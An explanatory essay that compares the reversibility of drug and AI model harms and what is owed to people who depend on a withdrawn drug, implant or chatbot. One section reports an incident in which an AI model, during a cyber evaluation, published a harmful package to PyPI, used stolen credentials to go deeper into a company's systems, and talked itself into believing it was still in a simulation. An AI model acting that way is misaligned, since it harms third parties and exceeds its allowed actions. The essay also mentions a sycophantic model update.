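Vigabatrin, an epilepsy drug sold as Sabril, can permanently narrow a patient's field of vision, sometimes causing tunnel vision. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the drug includes a boxed warning about this. Adults clear most of a dose within two or three days, but the lost vision does not return, and the loss may worsen after the patient stops taking the drug, according to the label text on PrescriberPoint's *Sabril (vigabatrin)*. No dose is known to be free of the risk. The label recommends eye tests at least every three months during treatment and another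 three to six months after it ends. Stopping early can limit the damage, but patients often do not notice milder losses.

Stopping a treatment can also cause harm. Fingolimod, sold as Gilenya, treats multiple sclerosis by keeping some immune cells out of the bloodstream. The FDA (2018) warned that after a patient stops taking the drug, the disease can become much worse than it was before treatment began. This is rare, but the resulting disability can be permanent. Neurology Reviews' *FDA warns stopping fingolimod linked to severe MS worsening* (2019) reported that the agency had identified 35 cases, which appeared two to 24 weeks after the last dose, mostly within 12 weeks. Unlike the damage from vigabatrin, which may remain after treatment ends, this harm occurs because treatment ends. An order to stop fingolimod suddenly would therefore end exposure to the drug's own risks but put patients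 at risk of severe worsening.

### Treatments that stay

The half-life formula does not apply to a therapy that becomes part of the patient, such as the gene therapy that caused leukaemia in boys with SCID-X1 years after a single treatment.

Infused cells can also multiply. *Phase I Trial of Inducible Caspase 9 T Cells* (Zhang, Raju and colleagues, 2019) reports on three adults who received genetically modified T cells after a stem cell transplant. In one, the modified cells still made up 11% of all T cells 3.6 years after the transplant. Another developed a lymphoma linked to the Epstein-Barr virus about five weeks after her infusion. Her modified T cells multiplied in response, and a single cell appears to have produced at least a million descendants. She had a fever of more than 40 °C and other signs of a cytokine release reaction, although she had received no more of the cells. The number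 of modified cells fell again as the lymphoma went away, and they may have helped to clear it.

In such a reaction, doctors can treat the symptoms or try to destroy the cells.

### An off switch inside the cell

The inducible caspase-9 gene, or iCasp9, gives doctors a way to destroy infused cells. Caspase-9 is a human enzyme that starts a cell's own process of self-destruction. Before the infusion, researchers add a gene for a modified version to the T cells:

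1. The modified enzyme is joined to a protein that a particular drug can bind. On its own it does almost nothing, so the cells live normally.
2. If the patient has a serious reaction, doctors give the drug, AP1903, also called rimiducid. It has little effect on cells without the gene.
3. The drug links the modified enzymes in pairs, which activates them.
4. The activated enzyme kills the cell that contains it.

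*Inducible apoptosis as a safety switch for adoptive cell therapy* (Di Stasi et al., 2011) reported the first test of the switch in patients. The five participants, aged three to 17, had received stem cells from a half-matched donor to treat relapsed acute leukaemia. Doctors remove nearly all the T cells from such a transplant because these cells might attack the patient's body, a reaction called graft-versus-host disease. But their removal leaves the patient poorly protected against infection for a year or more. The researchers therefore gave the patients some of the donor's T cells with the switch built in.

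Four of the five patients developed graft-versus-host disease, and each of those four received one dose of AP1903. The drug eliminated more than 90% of the modified T cells within 30 minutes, though a later paper on the same patients gives the time as two hours, which is also how long the infusion takes. The disease ended and did not return. There was no comparison group, but such a sudden fall in exactly the cells that carry the gene is hard to explain except as an effect of the drug.

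Zhou, Di Stasi and colleagues (2014) followed all ten patients who eventually joined the trial in *Long-term outcome after haploidentical stem cell transplant and infusion of T cells*. After treatment with the drug AP1903, the surviving modified cells multiplied again without bringing back graft-versus-host disease, and the patients regained their defences against viruses. The researchers could not explain why the drug permanently removed the harmful cells but spared enough useful ones, and thought it might be luck. One possible reason, according to the review *Smart control of CAR-T cells*, is that activated cells often make more of the modified enzyme, so the drug may kill the most dangerous cells first.

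The switch has since worked in a CAR-T therapy for leukaemia. A 26-year-old woman developed severe nerve toxicity, and doctors at UNC Lineberger, a cancer centre in North Carolina, gave her rimiducid. The number of modified cells in her blood fell by nearly 60% within four hours and by more than 90% within 24, and the toxicity almost disappeared within a day. This was slower than in the children, but much faster than waiting for the cells to die out.

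### What the switch cannot undo

Killing the modified cells does not repair tissue they have damaged, and it does not affect cells without the gene. The woman who had the lymphoma in Zhang's trial later received more modified cells and developed worsening stomach pain and diarrhoea. Her doctors suspected graft-versus-host disease and gave her AP1903. Within 30 minutes, the modified cells in her blood fell from 0.7 to 0.1 per microlitre, but she did not improve, even after a second dose. More than 99% of her circulating T cells had never carried the gene, and Zhang and colleagues thought the cells attacking her gut were probably unmodified too.

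Triggering the switch with AP1903 may also take away the benefit of the treatment, because donor T cells can attack leukaemia as well as healthy tissue. In the trial of ten patients, the cancer came back in three of the four who received AP1903 but in only one of the other six. Zhou and colleagues considered it premature to blame the switch. If AP1903 had no effect on relapse, chance alone would put at least three of the four relapses among the patients who received it about 12% of the time. One of the three patients who relapsed after AP1903 had also had active leukaemia at the time of the transplant. The concern is reasonable, but the trial was too small to settle it.

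In the first trial, the donor T cells that survived the switch grew back, so *Smart control of CAR-T cells* overstates the effect on those cells when it calls the switch a one-time, irrevocable measure. But a doctor who uses the switch cannot count on the cells growing back. The switch also does not remove every modified cell, so it may not prevent a later cancer that starts from just one of them.

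Doctors have rarely needed the switch. *Fully equipped CARs to address tumor heterogeneity* describes a trial in 27 children and young adults with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, in which doctors used it once, and a trial in childhood leukaemia and lymphoma in which they never used it. The switch must be built into the cells before infusion to be of any use to patients, and according to *CAR T-Cell Immunotherapy in Neuroautoimmune Diseases*, no approved CAR-T product contains it.

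### What an AI model leaves behind

Many effects of an AI model end with the session. If a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user may be annoyed and look elsewhere, but suffers no lasting harm. A wrong answer that the user recognises and ignores does no lasting harm either. Memory features are a partial exception, because information from a bad conversation can influence later ones until someone deletes it.

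Other effects persist outside the model, and switching it off does not touch them. How much anyone can repair depends on the kind of effect:

| What remains | Possible repair | What the repair may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A published falsehood | Correct or delete it | Copies, and readers who never see the correction |
| A harmful image of a real person | Ask websites to remove it | Private copies, and the distress already caused |
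| Faulty code merged into a program | Restore the earlier version | Damage done while the code was running |
| Leaked data | Replace passwords | Medical records and other facts that nobody can replace |
| Another model trained on the answers | Train it again without them | Copies of that model already in use |

Merged code, which programmers have accepted into a product, is often the easiest to repair because they normally keep every earlier version, though they still have to know which change caused the problem. Data leaks vary more in how easily they can be repaired. The owner of a stolen password can make it useless by changing it, but a patient whose diagnosis leaks has no similar remedy.

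A model trained on another model's answers is harder to deal with because it does not contain them as separate pieces of text that its developer could simply find and delete. Withdrawing the first model would stop it from supplying more training data but would not change the second model.

The remaining effects are on people. Someone may stop taking a medicine, lend money or leave a job because of bad advice from a chatbot. A quick correction may help if the person has not yet acted, and some decisions can be reversed afterwards with some loss. A corrected model may stop encouraging a delusion, but the person may go on believing it. OpenAI's weekly figures on distressed users do not show how long such beliefs last. If a chatbot contributes to a death, as the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege one did, correcting the model cannot undo it.

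After a patient stops taking a drug, the amount left in the body falls predictably without intervention, at a rate described by the drug's half-life. No similar formula applies to the effects of an AI model's output after the model is withdrawn. A false statement may disappear from view in a day or spread for years, depending on who copies it.

### A harmful package on 15 systems

One case shows how much of an AI model's effect on other people's computers can be cleaned up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which its models were supposed to attack fictional companies. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment.

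In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically examines new packages, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. It had first recognised that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

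Some parts of the clean-up took much longer than others. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, which prevented new downloads from the registry. But removal could not undo what the package had done on the 15 systems or take back the login details. A company in this position has to replace its passwords and keys, check which systems an intruder has entered and look for anything left behind.

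Repair also requires knowing that something has happened. Anthropic found the incident only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which affected three organisations. On 27 July it notified them and Irregular. By the announcement it had reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was working with them on repairs. It was still trying to contact the third.

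Anthropic also told PyPI about the incident and gave it technical details that could help identify related activity. Anthropic did not report what had happened on the other 14 systems that ran the package. Some may have been automatic scanners with nothing valuable on them, but their owners would need to check.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs of the problem. The stop was necessary and prevented further incidents of the same kind, but nearly all the repair required other work. The package was already gone from PyPI by then, and stopping the evaluations did not undo the theft of the login details.

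### Is software reversible, and are drugs not?

The table separates each product from its effects. People often mix these up when they say that a company can switch off or restore software but nobody can take a drug out of a patient. A drug counts as "recoverable" if the dose leaves the body or doctors can remove it, and a model does if the provider can stop every copy.

| Is the product recoverable? | Can anyone undo the effect, or does it pass? | Drug or therapy | AI model |
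|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A drug that clears and whose side effects pass | A hosted model's faulty code, found and reversed before it does damage |
| Yes | No | Vigabatrin, after permanent loss of vision | A hosted chatbot, after a death it contributed to |
| No, or only partly | Yes | Modified T cells, after the switch ended graft-versus-host disease but some cells survived | An open-weight model's false answer, corrected before anyone used it |
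| No | No | Gene therapy that caused a fatal leukaemia | A downloaded image generator, after a sexual image of a real person has spread |

Drugs and AI models both appear in every row, so neither half of the claim holds in general.

Many drugs leave the body without help, so the claim about drugs fails. The heart effects that led Aardvark to pause its trial, for example, were reversible. Clearance also has an advantage over most software repairs, because once the doses stop it happens in every patient, including those the sponsor has lost track of. Anthropic, by contrast, had to identify the affected organisations and contact them one by one. The claim is right about permanent injuries and about therapies that stay in the body, though researchers can make some of those therapies partly removable, as with the caspase-9 switch.

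Software can be restored to an earlier state if somebody controls it and has saved that state. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT‑4o, but a doctor cannot return a patient to their condition before a dose. Rolling back a hosted model restores only the provider's own systems. It does not restore another company's computers or undo the model's effects on users. If the weights are open, the provider also cannot take back the copies that others have downloaded.

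Most AI answers probably do no lasting harm, which could suggest that software is still more reversible than drugs on average. But most doses of most approved drugs do no lasting harm either, and an average is a poor guide to the cases in which people want to be able to stop a drug or model. The developer of a hosted model that writes code can prepare for faults by recording every change and making sure customers can restore earlier versions. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the same kind of records would help the company find and warn people who received a dangerous answer, but the warning would have to reach them before they acted on it.

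## What is owed to people who depend on what is withdrawn?

Stopping a drug or an AI model protects people from its harms, but also takes it away from those it was helping. Some may end up worse off than before they started, as patients occasionally do after they stop taking fingolimod. In drug research, sponsors have an ethical duty to plan for participants to keep receiving a treatment that has proved beneficial and reasonably safe. AI companies have no equivalent duty, although two have restored a product after protests.

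### What trial participants can expect

Post-trial access means that participants who still need a treatment can continue to receive it after the trial ends. The duty to provide this access is set out mainly in paragraph 34 of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), an international code of ethics for medical research. Sponsors and researchers must make the arrangements before the trial starts, and may supply the treatment themselves or have a health system or government do it. A research ethics committee must approve any exception, and participants must be told about the arrangements when they consent to the trial.

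In 2000 the Declaration of Helsinki stated that every participant should be assured of the best treatment the study identified. *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research* reports that later versions weakened this, partly because drug companies argued that they could not guarantee a drug that regulators had yet to approve. The 2013 version, reproduced in *Continued Access to Investigational Medicinal Products for Clinical Trial Participants* (Kelman, Kang and Crawford, 2019), said that sponsors, researchers and governments "should" provide for access after the trial. The 2024 version changed "should" to "must", but the Declaration is not a law, and it does not say how long access must last.

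Under the *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), supply of a trial treatment may end when the public health system offers it, or after a period agreed before the trial. The duty to keep supplying it is greater if stopping would take away a basic ability, such as communicating or living independently, and if people have no equally effective alternative. CIOMS accepts that sponsors may be unable to meet this duty in full if very many people qualify. At a minimum, researchers must put participants who need more care in touch with a suitable health service and pass on the relevant information. This also applies to people who received the placebo.

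A few countries legally require continued treatment after a trial. *Who should pay for the continuity of post-trial health care treatments?* (Iunes, Villar Uribe and colleagues, 2019) compared seven Latin American countries and South Korea, and found such laws only in Brazil and Chile. Chile's law required the institution authorised to run the trial or the company that registered the product to supply the treatment for as long as the patient benefited.

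Expanded access, also called compassionate use, is another way to get an unapproved drug. In the United States it is for people with a serious disease and no satisfactory alternative, including those who were never in a trial. A sponsor can use it to supply former trial participants, but can also refuse. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* counted 398 registered programmes, 61% of them funded by companies, alone or with others. The programmes supplied 210 experimental drugs, and the FDA later approved 76% of these. The FDA can also put expanded access on hold, so sponsors can't use it to get around a clinical hold.

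### Should the sponsor have to pay?

CIOMS gives two reasons for the duty. Participants help researchers by taking risks and providing data, so researchers owe them something in return (reciprocity). Researchers should also protect participants' health when they can (beneficence), and taking away a treatment that works can do harm. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* uses the term "deprivation harms" for what happens when a brain implant stops working and the patient's illness returns or a restored ability disappears.

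The main argument against the duty is that nobody may yet know whether the drug works. A patient who improves during a trial might have improved on a placebo. *Globalization in clinical drug development for sickle cell disease* found that only one of the trials it listed, STAND, had a plan that clearly provided for giving participants the drug afterwards. In that trial, the drug, crizanlizumab, proved no better than a placebo at preventing painful sickle cell crises, and the EU revoked its approval in 2023.

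Some developers add that participants knew what they were agreeing to. One developer interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* called the lack of access after first-in-human studies a grey area, because participants hear many times that they may not benefit. Accepting that a treatment might fail does not mean accepting that someone will take it away if it works, so this is a fair answer only to participants whom the treatment did not help.

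Cost is a more practical objection. Iunes and colleagues describe a meeting at which 51 officials, judges, academics, patient representatives and others considered a hypothetical breast cancer drug. In this scenario, about 30% of trial participants would have benefited from another six months of treatment. The group recommended that sponsors pay for it, but some feared that companies would then run fewer trials in their countries. Nobody from the drug industry took part, which probably made it easier to agree on this recommendation.

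The cost of this duty depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a trial has 1,000 participants, 30% of them need the drug afterwards, and a month's supply costs $1,000 per person (an invented price). Six more months would cost $1.8 million, and ten years would cost $36 million. A fixed period agreed in advance is therefore a reasonable compromise if somebody else can take over the supply when it ends. NIH teaching material describes an HIV trial whose sponsor ran a two-year extension, with free drugs from the manufacturers, to give countries time to license the drugs and supply them through national programmes.

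The MRCT Center's *Ethics Committees Post Trial Continued Access Resource* (2025) describes continued access as a shared responsibility that should be settled before a trial begins, but many trials do not settle it. Iunes and colleagues cite a review of 312 trials on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis from 2004 to 2007, of which only four mentioned continued treatment. A later analysis of the EU's trial register found that 54% of trials in high-income countries had no plan for continued access, compared with 38% in poorer countries. Sponsors in high-income countries may assume that the health system will take over, but more than half of the trials without a plan in those countries involved vulnerable people.

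Seralegne, Wangamati and colleagues (2025), in *Post-trial access practices in conducted clinical trials*, surveyed people who had run trials on malaria, tuberculosis and neglected tropical diseases in sub-Saharan Africa. Of 300 people invited, 37 answered, and 16 (43%) had made no arrangements for post-trial access. The true share may well be higher, because people who had made plans were probably more willing to reply. The survey also counted meetings and data-sharing plans as arrangements, so reporting an arrangement did not mean that any participant received a drug.

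### Implants that outlive their makers

A promise of continued access is worth little if the company that made it runs out of money. This is clearest with implants, because patients still have the device in their bodies and may need parts, software and repairs for life.

Argus II was a retinal implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. A camera in a pair of glasses sent pictures to a small computer the user wore, which sent signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patches of light, which could help them find a doorway or a kerb. More than 350 people received the implant. Most of them received it after regulators had approved it, so a rule about trial participants would not have covered them.

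Second Sight stopped making its Argus II eye implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described the consequences in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022). Users whose equipment broke had to look for spare parts themselves. When one man needed a brain scan, his doctors could not find out from the company whether an MRI was safe with the implant. A woman whose implant had failed left it in her eye because surgery to remove it had its own risks.

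Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, lost a brain implant she had received in a trial. The device, made by NeuroVista, recorded her brain activity and used coloured lights on an external unit to show how likely a seizure was. Before the trial she could not go to the supermarket alone, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reports that the first warning came while she was at the hairdresser and gave her enough time to get home to bed.

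NeuroVista ran out of money, and the participants had to have their implants removed. Leggett had come to feel that the device was part of her, and she and her husband tried to buy it. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) studies her case and asks whether such removals raise human rights issues. Her wish to keep the device is easy to understand, but without a company to maintain it, she would eventually have been in the same position as the Argus II users.

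Both problems are easier to solve before surgery than after a bankruptcy. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* recommends that a study not start unless there is enough money for participants to have the implant removed or to keep it, with spare parts and repairs. Few sponsors seem to plan for this. *The ethics of explantation* quotes a finding that most sponsors of brain-implant trials pay neither for removal nor for a rechargeable battery, and *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* describes participants who were willing to take out second mortgages to keep their devices.

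### Alosetron

Patients who want a withdrawn product back sometimes get it. The FDA approved alosetron (Lotronex) in February 2000 for women whose irritable bowel syndrome mainly caused diarrhoea. Some patients then developed ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, or severe constipation that led to surgery. Several died. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew the drug that November after failing to agree with the FDA on how to limit the risk.

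Thousands of patients wrote to the FDA asking for alosetron back, and some said that without it they could hardly leave home. In June 2002 the FDA allowed it back for women with severe symptoms whom other treatments had not helped. They had to start on half the earlier dose and sign an agreement about the risks, and their doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme.

In one of the main trials, 41% of women on alosetron had adequate relief, compared with 29% on a placebo. About two in every 1,000 women developed ischaemic colitis within three months. Treating 1,000 women would give adequate relief to about 120 more of them than a placebo would, and cause about two cases of colitis. Whether the relief is worth the risk depends on how badly the disease affects them, which is a good reason to reserve the drug for the worst cases.

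The FDA could learn from the letters how much some patients had lost, but not how safe alosetron was, because people who had done well on it had good reason to write and those who had died could not. An editorial in The Lancet accused the FDA of being too close to the manufacturer. The best answer to that criticism is that the FDA restricted who could get the drug instead of returning it to everyone who wanted it.

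### Replika and GPT‑4o

Replika is an app in which people create a chatbot companion, and many of its users had romantic or sexual conversations with theirs. In February 2023 the Garante, the Italian regulator that acted against ChatGPT the next month, ordered the developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile users. Within days, and without warning from Luka, Replika's chatbots were refusing sexual conversations in other countries as well. Users wrote that they had lost a partner, and the moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide helplines. In late March, Luka restored the earlier version for people who had joined before 1 February.

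In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues studied the change using Reddit posts and experiments. Users who felt their companion had become someone else were more likely to mourn it and value the new version less. The study is good evidence that the distress was real, but people who post on a forum about Replika are probably more attached to it than most users. The study also doesn't show how long the distress lasted.

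Something similar happened at OpenAI on a larger scale. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o, whose April update had been too flattering, from ChatGPT. After protests, paying subscribers got GPT‑4o back within a week, and Sam Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired it. On 29 January 2026 the company gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could still mean several hundred thousand people.

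*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the "Keep4o" campaign against the removal of GPT‑4o. In 402 of them (27%), users expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Other users had lost a work tool after spending a long time learning how the model behaved and writing prompts that suited it. One called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Only 93 posts (6%) expressed both kinds of dependence.

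*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of about 57,400 posts by theme. Roughly 15% were about people's experiences with GPT‑4o, another 15% about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and 10% about users' rights and AI governance. Users also discussed how much notice they got and whether the replacements were ready.

These studies show what the campaigners cared about, but not how many ChatGPT users were distressed. People who didn't mind the change, or welcomed it, had little reason to post under the campaign's name, and one determined person can write hundreds of posts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions to the switch, has the same limitation. It quotes selected comments, ranging from one by someone who "cried all morning" to complaints about GPT‑5's reasoning.

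The studies also interpret the protests differently. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the campaign expressed grief rather than a rational assessment of what users had lost. That may be true of many people who saw GPT‑4o as a companion. But it is unfair to those whose work depended on the model, and even a grieving user may be right that a replacement is worse for their purposes.

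### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Several families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides or self-harm. In autumn 2025 the company decided to end these chats for users under 18, about 10% of its users. It limited them to two hours of chat a day until 25 November, then ended the chats but still let them read their old conversations, according to Origo's *Végleg kitiltja a tiniket a népszerű MI chatbot* (2025).

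Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reported that the company had more than 20 million monthly users, although Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* gave a lower figure. The company kept the service running while it looked for a buyer, and warned that it would close the platform if nobody offered to continue it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that users could export their data or delete their accounts, and that the company intended to warn subscribers before changing any paid features.

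On 2 December Character.AI named a buyer, a new company called Smirks and Pangs, which would pay $24.7 million in cash (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the buyer would not receive the accounts and data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The sale still needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

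For most users, the bankruptcy had not yet ended the service. But keeping it running meant giving millions of intimate conversations to a company the users had not chosen. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block the auction for this reason. A company that cannot find a buyer may close, as Figgs AI did in 2024. Forristal's *The AI graveyard* reports that Figgs AI, a similar service, had attracted more than a million users, but its developers could no longer afford to offer it for free.

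### Who got the product back?

| What the company removed | Warning | Who got it back |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's romantic features, February 2023 | None | People who had joined before 1 February |
| GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Paying subscribers |
| Character.AI's chats for under-18s, November 2025 | About four weeks | Nobody |
| GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Nobody |

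The FDA returned alosetron to the patients with the greatest medical need. Luka and OpenAI restored access based on when users had joined or whether they paid. Those rules are easy to apply, and a company that changes a product has good reason to put the people who paid for it first. But the rules have little to do with need. A lonely person using the free version of ChatGPT may have depended on GPT‑4o far more than a subscriber who occasionally preferred its style.

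Companies now promise more warning than Luka gave, but none of the promises described here guarantees continued access. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and both it and OpenAI recommend replacements. When OpenAI announced GPT‑4o's retirement, it pointed users to newer models whose tone they could adjust.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to ask each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models. Anthropic's reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, the usefulness of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. After a trial run with Claude Sonnet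 3.6, it published a support page for people moving between models.

Preserving a withdrawn model's weights is like storing the plans and spare parts for the Argus II retinal implant. The model could be revived later, but people who relied on it cannot use it in the meantime, and the promise to keep the weights may lapse if the company closes.

### Does dependence create a duty of continued access?

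People who think AI companies owe something to users who depend on a withdrawn model can point out that the companies encourage this dependence and profit from it. They give a chatbot a personality, let it remember past conversations and charge a monthly fee. A user cannot get the same hosted model from anyone else. Reciprocity adds a modest argument, since users' ratings have helped OpenAI train its models, though users did not take on risk for the sake of science as trial participants do.

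The dependence may itself be the harm. If a chatbot keeps someone from friends or treatment, giving it back will prolong the problem, and the user's wish to have it back is poor evidence that it was helping them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. But a strong wish to keep something does not show that it is harmful either. Leggett badly wanted to keep her implant, which had restored much of her independence.

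The Declaration of Helsinki requires continued access only to treatments that are beneficial and reasonably safe, so a drug stopped because it is dangerous does not qualify. Drug companies apply the same limit. Roche published a policy on continued access in 2013, as Kelman and colleagues explain, and its trial plans rule out further supply if it has reasonable concerns about the drug's safety. The duty to hand patients over to other care remains, because people harmed by a drug may need it most.

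By the same reasoning, a company that withdraws a model because it is harming users has no duty to keep it available to them, but should help them manage without it. A company that retires a model to save money cannot justify a short deadline by the risk of harm. OpenAI said it retired GPT‑4o because few people still chose it. If that was the only reason, 15 days' notice was too short for people who had built their work or daily routine around the model, and it was hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of plenty of notice. If OpenAI was also worried about the model's effect on vulnerable users, it should have told them.

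The strength of the claim also depends on what the model does for the user, as it does under the CIOMS guidelines. Someone who cannot speak and relies on a model to communicate has a stronger claim than someone who uses it for entertainment, unless a newer model does the job equally well, as one often will. Companionship is harder to replace because the user is attached to a particular character.

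### Which drug practices carry over?

Of the protections owed to trial participants, advance notice carries over best to users of AI models. It gives people time to save their conversations, test a replacement and say goodbye if they want to. It suits planned retirements much better than emergencies, because a dangerous model would keep doing harm during the notice period. Customers of Fable 5 had only hours' notice when the US government ordered its suspension. A company can prepare for an emergency by testing a fallback model and writing the message to users in advance.

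Whether tapering helps is less certain. Doctors reduce the dose of some drugs gradually because the body has adapted to them and needs time to readjust. Character.AI's two-hour limit resembles a taper, but nobody has shown that spending less time with a chatbot each day makes losing it easier. A company that is retiring a model anyway could test this by removing it at once for some randomly chosen users and gradually for others, then comparing how the two groups feel a month later. It should not run this test with a model that endangers its users.

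Transferring people to other care is harder for an AI company than for a researcher, who knows each participant and can call a clinic. The company can see who uses a model for many hours a day, but it would have to examine private conversations to learn who is in trouble. It can at least show all users where to find help, as Replika's forum moderators did without being asked. The alosetron approach is even harder to apply, because it relies on doctors to decide who needs the drug, and no one makes that judgement for a chatbot's users.

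AI companies could also follow the advice on implants and set money aside before anyone depends on the product. If Character.AI had kept losing money at its reported rate, giving 60 days' notice would have cost it $16 million to $18 million, about two-thirds of the cash its buyer offered for the whole business. A company that only kept its servers running would spend less, but it would still need the money when it was least likely to have it.

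## Who is told why a trial or a model was stopped?

Patients who lose a drug, customers who lose a model, and companies with similar products need to know whether the product was stopped because it was dangerous, ineffective or unprofitable. Yet the FDA normally sends its reasons for a clinical hold only to the sponsor, and the main AI laws do not require a company to publish its reasons for withdrawing a model. In both fields, the public mostly depends on what the company chooses to disclose.

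### What the public learns about a hold

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), the FDA will not disclose that an IND exists unless someone has already made its existence public. The hold letter is part of the IND file, so the agency generally keeps it confidential too.

People inside the trial learn more. The sponsor has to tell the trial's doctors to stop giving the drug, and the doctors tell the participants. Even without a hold, a sponsor has 15 days to tell the FDA and every doctor testing the drug about a serious and unexpected side effect that it may have caused. Someone who has received an experimental biological product can also ask the FDA for any adverse reaction report about that use, under a rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Confidentiality of data and information in an investigational new drug notice*.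 A patient considering another company's trial of a similar product has no such right.

A listed company usually announces a hold if the news could affect its share price, but a university has no shareholders to inform. Nearly everything the public knows about the hold on evenamide comes from Newron, including the summary of the FDA's reasons. Newron gave a lot of detail, but it also chose which figures to present with those reasons.

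In 2001 the FDA proposed to publish safety data, trial plans and other information from investigational new drug applications (INDs) for gene therapies and for transplants of animal tissue into people. It argued that these treatments could spread infections to the public or accidentally alter genes that patients pass on, according to BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure*. Two boys in the French gene therapy trial had leukaemia by the end of 2002, but the proposal never took effect, and the agency withdrew it in 2016, according to FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies*.

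More recently, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, argued that if the FDA disclosed which products companies are testing, it could then disclose clinical holds too. The FDA's plans for 2027 include more openness about drugs still in trials, according to Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026), but do not appear to include a promise to publish hold letters.

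### One line in a register

Anyone can read ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register. When a sponsor suspends, terminates or withdraws a trial that US law requires it to register, it must update the entry within 30 days and say why the trial stopped. The sponsor writes this explanation, in no more than 250 characters. The law does not cover most Phase 1 trials, so the public may never see even a short explanation of why a first-in-human trial stopped.

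In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed the explanations for 28,561 stopped trials. They trained a language model on several thousand hand-sorted explanations, then used it to sort the rest. The most common reason was too few participants (37%). In 7.6% of cases, the drug did not seem to work or the trial was unlikely to show that it did, and 3.4% of trials stopped because of safety or side effects. The smaller percentages are approximate, because the sorting was imperfect and the people who checked it sometimes disagreed.

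Sponsors gave these reasons themselves, and the study found a sign that they are sometimes incomplete. The researchers looked for genetic evidence linking each drug's target in the body to the disease the drug was meant to treat, because drugs with such evidence are more likely to succeed. As expected, the evidence was weaker for trials stopped because of poor results, but not for trials stopped because of Covid-19, which disrupted trials of good and bad drugs alike. The evidence was also weaker for trials stopped because of a shortage of participants, which suggests that, unlike the Covid-19 disruption, those shortages were not simply bad luck.

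Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suspect that some of these sponsors had lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they gave in the register. Alternatively, doctors and patients may have been less willing to take part in trials of unpromising drugs. In that case the sponsors told the truth, but a reader would still not learn that the drug was the underlying problem.

Some sponsors give no reason. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* found no stated reason for 10% of 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university hospitals. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* counted 57 trials of treatments for brain tumours and related cancers as discontinued, and found a registered reason for only 24 of them. Many of the others had an "unknown" status, which usually means nobody had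 updated the entry. The researchers emailed 24 authors to ask what had happened, and two answered.

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence, characteristics, and publication of discontinued randomized trials*, used the records of six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, so they could also find trials that had left no public trace. Of 1,017 randomised trials that the committees approved between 2000 and 2003, 253 stopped early. Researchers told the ethics committee about only 96 of those 253 stops, although the committee could have used the information when it judged later trials. The discontinued trials were also more likely to remain unpublished (55%, compared with 34% of completed trials).

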